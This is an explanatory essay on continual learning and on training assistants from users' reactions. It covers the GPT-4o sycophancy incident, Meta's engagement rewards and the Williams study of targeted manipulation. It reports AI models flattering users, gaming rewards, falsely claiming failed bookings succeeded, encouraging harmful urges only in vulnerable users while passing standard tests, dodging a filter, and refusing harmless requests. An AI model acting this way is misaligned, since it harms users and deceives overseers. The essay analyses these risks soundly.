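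Li and colleagues first ran their tests on MemoryBench, Ai and colleagues' benchmark in which a language model plays the user. SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Hindsight training on the whole message reached only 49.6, and the four memory systems they tested scored below the model without memory. They then used 15,000 stored examples of real feedback. With these, Ministral, a 14-billion-weight model, gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

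Simulated users gave much more useful feedback than real ones. Another model judged 97% of simulated users' first reactions in the MemoryBench training data to be relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50% of real users' first reactions. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a deployed assistant would learn.

Using separate adapters for the two kinds of lesson helped, as Ministral's MemoryBench score fell from 53.2 to 51.1 when one adapter handled both. Teaching the second adapter when not to intervene had a larger effect on IFEval, where the score fell from 69.7 to 57.6 without that training. But the second adapter has no information about who is asking. It might learn to use American cups when a recipe measures butter in sticks, but if the request contains no such clue, choosing cups still requires either a note about the user or weights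 trained for that user.

### What happens after weeks of updates?

One or two rounds of training can't show whether small errors build up. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated deployments of small models, some lasting a year. The shopping model kept its gains when it learned from true outcomes, but lost them in five one-year runs in which it judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction. In those runs, its average exam score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and was 5 at the end of the year. In shorter runs, four adapter designs, including some that froze earlier lessons, didn't prevent the decline.

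Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to train on. The first night gives better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. In 20 runs, a separate model read the users' reactions and chose the training examples. Seven of these runs trained on a failed attempt the first night, and six of the seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything.

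Training only on correct examples can also harm a model if the examples are unbalanced. In the customer-service simulation, a model with 1.7 billion weights practised airline and retail tasks and trained only on real successes. About three quarters of these were airline tasks, which were easier for it. After 30 days, its success rate had risen from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fallen from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only three runs and 40 telecom test tasks, but telecom scores fell in all six runs that trained on true outcomes, including those with a smaller model.

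An assistant that trains on whatever its users praise could narrow in the same way. Most of its training examples would come from tasks it already does well, and few or none would cover its rarer skills. A developer could balance the examples, but Kongsilp did not test this.

None of these four experiments trained a model on live users:

| Study | Source of feedback | What training changed | Main result | Effect on other abilities |
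|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Stored logs of real users; simulated users for personalization | The model's weights | Qwen3-8B up 2.6 points on AlpacaEval | Little or no loss |
| Dong and colleagues | Text games | The model's weights | Frozen Lake wins up from 7.3% to 31.1% | IFEval close to the original |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated users; stored logs of real users | Two adapters | Qwen3-8B up 6.7 points on MemoryBench | MMLU-Pro almost unchanged |
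| Kongsilp | Simulated users | One adapter | Lasting gains from true outcomes, decline from self-judging | Telecom success down from 32% to 10% |

### Is there one best way to update?

The July 2026 study that measured forgetting of Wikipedia facts compared eight update methods on Qwen3-8B. Some trained the weights, some rewrote the model's instructions, and others compressed new information into small add-ons or temporary weight changes. The best method depended on what had changed in the world.

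The model learned new subjects by training on tool use, then finance questions, then biology. Self-distillation was the most dependable approach, and one version finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three. The same version did badly on changed facts, halving the score on facts that had stayed the same. Keeping a model close to its past behaviour helps when what it learned before is still true, but interferes when some of it is now false.

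Online reinforcement learning worked better on changed facts. The method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to one question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It raised the score on changed facts by 6.2 points in the second round, the largest gain from any method that trained the weights. But the rewards in that test were based on known correct answers.

GRPO did much worse when the reward was noisy. The researchers gave the model annual reports that US companies had filed between 2015 and 2020 and asked whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. After GRPO training, accuracy dropped on both past and future years. Even when a sensible reading of a report suggests that the price will rise, it can fall for unrelated reasons. If the sensible answer is right 55% of the time, the other answer is rewarded 45% of the time. Users' reactions can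 mislead training in a similar way. For example, customers thanked Kongsilp's agent for bookings that had failed.

Forgetting also occurred without any change to the weights. A method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the version that scores best. It improved the model's answers to finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it rewrote the prompt for biology. GEPA also learned the changed Wikipedia facts best of all, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. This weakens the argument that written notes avoid catastrophic forgetting. Notes avoid it if software only adds to them, but a prompt of limited length has to lose something when software rewrites it.

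*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used a single small model, so its ranking of methods may not hold for larger ones. Whatever the model's size, a day of conversations with an assistant can contain a changed fact, a new skill and a lot of noise, and a developer would have to tell them apart before choosing how to train.

### Weights that change while the model runs

Google researchers have tried changing the design of the model itself. Their Titans architecture, from December 2024, adds a small memory module to a language model. When the input is surprising, the module stores it by adjusting its own weights, while the main model's weights stay fixed. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a model whose parts update at different speeds. Fast parts take in new information, and slow parts preserve what the model learned earlier. The researchers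 used this design to build a model called Hope.

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights and 30 billion tokens of text, and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining text was at least 100 times larger than Hope's. In a related test, the researchers modified an existing 8-billion-weight model and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. The modified model, with three update speeds, scored nearly as well as when it learned one language alone.

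Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning wasn't a new idea and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He warned that a model with several learning systems is hard to control, because nobody can easily tell which one caused a mistake. He also objected that people still had to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model should update when. This objection applies to the conversation methods too, since researchers chose the logs, filters and training schedules.

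Serving such a model to many people would also be expensive because, as with personal adapters, each user or session would need its own copy of the weights that change.

### Did 2026 bring a solution?

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said that it updates its general assistant's weights from live use. Cursor says it does this, but only for a coding agent. Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok but did not specify the method.

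The largest companies' publications still describe a series of separate models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model. Anthropic replied in early December with a similar chart that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These charts cover only pretraining, so they can't rule out later updates from use, but Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model's identifier never change.

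Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety work could keep up. If the released models' weights stay fixed during the pause, complaints about Claude that require new weights to fix will have to wait until it ends.

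Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, as quoted by Transformer. He made the prediction on the podcast No Priors, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). With less than four weeks of the year left, there is no public evidence of a solution, if that means a general assistant that learns by updating its weights after release and keeps its earlier abilities. Outsiders can't check whether a laboratory has such a system and uses it only internally.

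The prediction is more accurate under a looser definition of continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, extends the term beyond training weights without forgetting to include agents that store new abilities outside the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* forecast that better use of notes and long inputs would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. That is closer to what the large assistants now offer, although Ai and colleagues' results suggest that models still learn skills poorly from notes. Douglas's word "satisfying" could fit either definition.

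Other forecasts are harder to fault. In June 2025, Patel doubted that continual learning would be solved within the next few years, and no public result has yet proved him wrong. In August 2025, Amodei said the problem might be less difficult than it seems, but he didn't say when it would be solved. The 2026 experiments partly support him, since fairly simple methods improved small models with little forgetting. These results are still far from Bing Liu's standard, which requires a model to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces, and learn without overwriting what it already knows.

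## What does faster feedback do to an assistant's behaviour?

A company that trains an assistant on users' reactions has to decide which reactions to reward and how soon to act on them. The reward determines which behaviours training favours. A shorter feedback delay allows more rounds of training per month and keeps the data better matched to the current model. The reward can cause problems even when updates are slow, and these are easily mistaken for effects of speed. Ordinary release-based training produced GPT-4o, the best-known case of an assistant that learned to please its users too much.

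### What went wrong with GPT-4o?

The April 2025 update combined the new reward signal from users' ratings with other changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings contained useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply.

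Before release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model. The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a model trained to earn those ratings should do well on such a test.

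After the rollout on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company edited the system prompt late on 27 April. It could begin restoring the earlier version of the model on 28 April because it still had a fixed copy and knew from experience how that version behaved with the same users.

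The first statement said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. "Short-term" here refers to how soon a person judges a reply, not how soon the model is trained on that judgement. A thumbs-up given ten seconds after reading a flattering answer is short-term feedback even if OpenAI trains on it three months later. Waiting longer to release the update would not have changed what the rating measured.

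After the incident, OpenAI decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early test for users who wanted to give feedback. Updating a model every five hours would leave little time for either kind of testing.

Training can amplify sycophancy without any new feedback, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains. The paper proves that in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), stronger training against a fixed reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies the model could already give. A standard formula for the trained model helps to show why:

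π_β(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training pushes toward higher reward. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and the reward is 0.6 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting them. After training, the odds of agreeing are 0.25 × exp(0.1β). The model agrees about 40% of the time when β is 10, and about 83% when β is 30. The reward is the same in both cases, and neither involves user reactions to new replies.

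User ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, although a later attempt to replicate this on OpenAI's base models failed.

### What do different reactions teach a model?

Meta tested one kind of reaction in its Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, though they do so for only about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. The reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted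 hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%. Both versions trained on hearts also scored somewhat lower on safety. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

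The rise in "bye" is a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, even though users who liked a conversation that ended with a goodbye didn't necessarily want more goodbyes. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

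Another team at Meta found a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. When the model asked a clarifying question, they often left it unrated and rated the final answer instead, so a reward model trained on the ratings favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. The team used the reward model's predictions only to help choose example replies for fine-tuning, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

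The companion app Chai rewarded the opposite of a goodbye. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had a chatbot with 6 billion weights write four replies at a time. A small reward model picked the one to show, so the chatbot's own weights didn't change. In a 30-day test, the team compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

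| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. But the reward that lengthened conversations most in the 30-day test did the least to bring people back, so two measures of engagement can favour different behaviour. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal and didn't measure whether users were better off for spending more time with the chatbot.

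One experiment looked more closely at such side effects. Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of user behaviour, such as whether the user would gain an insight, complain or come back within a week. They then tested different combinations of these signals as rewards, using simulated users.

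Rewarding only agreement from the user produced a predicted gain in returning users 95% as large as the team's preferred mix of 26 signals did. But the simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less, not feeling better. A company that tracked only returning users and signs of distress could have mistaken this result for a success. Rewarding long messages instead led users to dwell on their troubles.

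The team trained a version of Ash on the 26-signal mix and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 real users, while a similar number used the existing version. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Users also expressed more insight and appreciation. These results suggest that a company can train on reactions without the obvious failures if it balances many signals and checks them first. The team didn't measure symptoms in the test, so the results don't establish that users' mental health improved. Users also agreed with the new version more often, which could mean that they trusted it more or that it flattered them more.

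### Can a model learn to manipulate a few users?

An average can hide what happens to a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on good or bad ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, and the ratings from those conversations became the data for the next round.

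In one setting, the assistant tried to book travel but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged those urges. The model learned to do this within a few rounds, even though it had safety training and gave sensible advice at first.

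The most worrying result came when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model. An A/B test could easily miss this too. If replies to 2% of users became 50 points worse on some scale and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 1 point.

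Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from making the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

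The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat a small group differently without anyone planning it. The training used one shared set of weights, so this kind of personalization doesn't require separate weights for each user. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and no real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a product.

### What does speed add?

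The speed of updates matters because the harmful behaviour in the Williams experiment grew from round to round. If the behaviour took five rounds to become serious, that would be 300 days for a company that released a new model every 60 days, but 25 hours for one with Cursor's five-hour cycle. Training can be quick even for a fairly large model. Each of Meta's runs on heart reactions took one to two days on 256 processors.

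Fresher data can also change what each round does, although this comparison assumes that a round does the same thing at either speed. In the closest thing to a direct test, Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the fresher prompts increased engagement depth (how much active users engaged) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) by 1.6% compared with the older ones.

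Fresher data made training better at increasing engagement, which was the company's goal. If the reward had favoured flattery, fresher data might also have made training better at producing flattery. The test didn't measure sycophancy or users' wellbeing, and it changed the age of the prompts but not the time between updates. No published experiment appears to have trained the same assistant on the same reward at two different speeds and compared the side effects.

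Delay also has risks, because reward models go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to 23 September 2024. It picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of pairs from the 23 September batch but only 57.2% of pairs from the 18 October batch, where guessing would give 50%. After they added the October data, accuracy on the October batch rose to 72.1%. A company that trains an assistant heavily against an old reward model may therefore be optimising for preferences that no longer match what people ask for.

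Even a recent reward model can be wrong. The reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's character model above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high win rate, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a live A/B test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Real users' behaviour revealed a fault that the automatic score had hidden, which supports the argument that Cursor's engineers make for live feedback. But the test took seven days, and a company that updated its model every five hours would produce about 34 versions in that time.

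Users also change in response to the model, and this takes time to measure. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model's score can rise because it leads people to send prompts it handles well. In an invented example, an assistant succeeds at 90% of simple requests and 50% of hard ones. If half the requests are simple, it succeeds 70% of the time. If people give up on hard requests until 80% are simple, its success rate rises to 82%, although it is no better at either kind. A short test can also miss the benefit of a real improvement, because people may take weeks to notice that they can ask for more.

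A model can also relearn its own habits from the conversations it trains on. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so the reward couldn't favour emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. When an earlier version of the model wrote those turns, its habits can carry over to the next version. With frequent updates, this can happen many times a month unless the developer cleans the prompts, as Meta now does.

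### Does repeated retraining narrow what people see?

Recommenders have been retraining on data they influenced for much longer than assistants have. Most of the evidence on the effects of repeated retraining comes from simulations, because outsiders rarely get access to a platform's data for long enough to observe them.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained after every step of a simulation. The 100 simulated users chose among recommended items, and ten new items arrived at each step. The retrained recommenders used data that their earlier recommendations had influenced. More rounds of training made users' choices more alike but no better for them. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had become most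 similar to other people's.

Some similarity is harmless, because people with the same tastes will choose the same things. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that recreates this experiment, explains that the loop made users more alike than they would have been with recommendations that perfectly matched their preferences. This is the most direct evidence that retraining itself has an effect, but the comparison is imperfect because the recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of data from before any recommendations, while those that trained repeatedly had only ten. Because the simulated users' preferences never changed, the experiment can show that retraining narrows what people choose, but not that it changes what they want.

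Later simulations disagree about whether each person's choices become narrower. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used data on Amazon purchases and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer popular items. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added data on music listening and found that simulated users who followed recommendations more often made more varied choices than those who followed them less. But when the researchers fixed how often users followed recommendations and tracked the same users over time, each person's choices became less varied under every recommender.

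The recommender may not be the main cause of that result. The share of choices that followed recommendations mainly affected how varied the simulated users' choices were at the start, not how that variety changed later. When the users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were items that were popular overall or that they had already chosen, which could narrow their choices even without a recommender.

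The recommender's design also matters. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which the only one of five recommenders to increase the variety of video game sales, compared with no recommendations, was designed to favour less popular items. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) notes growing concern that such simulations use very different methods and often don't explain their assumptions clearly.

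Studies of real users are just as divided. Among those that Barlacchi and colleagues review, some found that recommendations reduced the variety of music people listened to. Others found that individuals explored more while total sales became more concentrated. A large experiment that Guess and others published in 2023 found no short-term effect on political attitudes. This is evidence against the strongest claims about filter bubbles, but it doesn't rule out slower effects.

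These field studies compare different kinds of feeds or recommendations, not different retraining schedules, so they can't show whether a feed that retrains every minute affects people more than one that retrains every night. The case that faster retraining does more harm therefore depends mostly on simulations, and of these only Chaney's directly compares one round of training with many.

### How can ten harmless updates add up?

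Slow drift, like the falling refusal rate described earlier, can go undetected even if the test scores contain no noise. In an invented example, each of ten updates makes an assistant agree with users' mistakes in an additional 0.5% of test conversations. The developer's test flags an update only if it changes this rate by more than 1 percentage point, so it flags none of the ten, although the rate rises by 5 points in total.

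| Update | Change from the previous checkpoint | Change from the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, not flagged | 0.5, not flagged |
| 2 | 0.5, not flagged | 1.0, not flagged |
| 3 | 0.5, not flagged | 1.5, flagged |
| 10 | 0.5, not flagged | 5.0, flagged |

All ten updates pass when each is compared with the previous checkpoint, but a comparison with a fixed reference flags the third update. If updates came every five hours, the third would arrive after 15 hours and the full change would take just over two days.

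A test against a fixed reference also flags improvements, so a person has to decide which changes to keep, and those decisions can shift the standard along with the model. Suppose a reviewer accepts a 1.5-point change at the third update and makes that checkpoint the new reference. The test will then flag the sixth and ninth updates, and if the reviewer accepts those too, they will have approved a total change of 4.5 points.

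The changes to GPT-4o added up in a similar way, but within a single release. Unlike a company that updates continuously, OpenAI had one finished model, so it could have measured their combined effect before anyone outside the company depended on the model.

### Are small updates easier to fix?

Supporters of frequent updates can argue that such updates make faults easier to find and undo. When a release combines many changes, engineers may struggle to identify the one that caused a problem. In its early assessment, OpenAI could say only that each of several changes may have helped make its model more flattering. If the changes had arrived one at a time, the company might have seen which one was responsible. With ten saved checkpoints and a test for the fault, engineers can find the update that introduced it by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, which takes at most four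 tests.

A small update may also do less harm before the company reverses it. GPT-4o's new behaviour reached all of its users within two days. A company with a fast cycle can send an update to a few people, watch what they do and fix any problem the same day instead of waiting for the next release. It can withdraw one small update without losing months of other improvements.

Meta's character models provide some evidence that developers can correct unwanted behaviour over successive versions. In one set of tests, the fifth and sixth versions refused more than 30% of harmless requests, but by the fifteenth version the figure was around 20%. Emoji use jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions, and the team brought it down over the next three. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, although it relied on people monitoring the model and changing its data. After the public launch,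 new versions came out about every five weeks, so a correction that took a few versions took several months. A faster cycle could have shortened that. Cursor, for example, could deploy fixes for Composer's reward hacks within hours.

The argument is strongest for sudden faults that someone is measuring. If a coding agent starts producing broken tool calls on Tuesday afternoon, the cause is much easier to find when there are only a few recent updates to check. But a developer with a good test can also run it on a large release. In the invented example, the test that caught the third small update would have caught a single 5-point change before release, and no users would have been affected.

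Small updates should help most when no test covers the problem and the company has to rely on complaints or testers' impressions. But a gradual change is also harder for people to notice, and harder to reverse because there may be no single bad update to remove. The company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the drift began, losing the useful changes made since, and discard training data from conversations that the drifting model had influenced.

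OpenAI recognized its mistake within two days of completing the rollout, partly because of feedback from users who had talked to the previous version of GPT-4o earlier that week. If the model had instead become slightly more flattering every five hours for a month, or about 144 times, many of those users might not have remembered its earlier answers clearly enough to notice the change.
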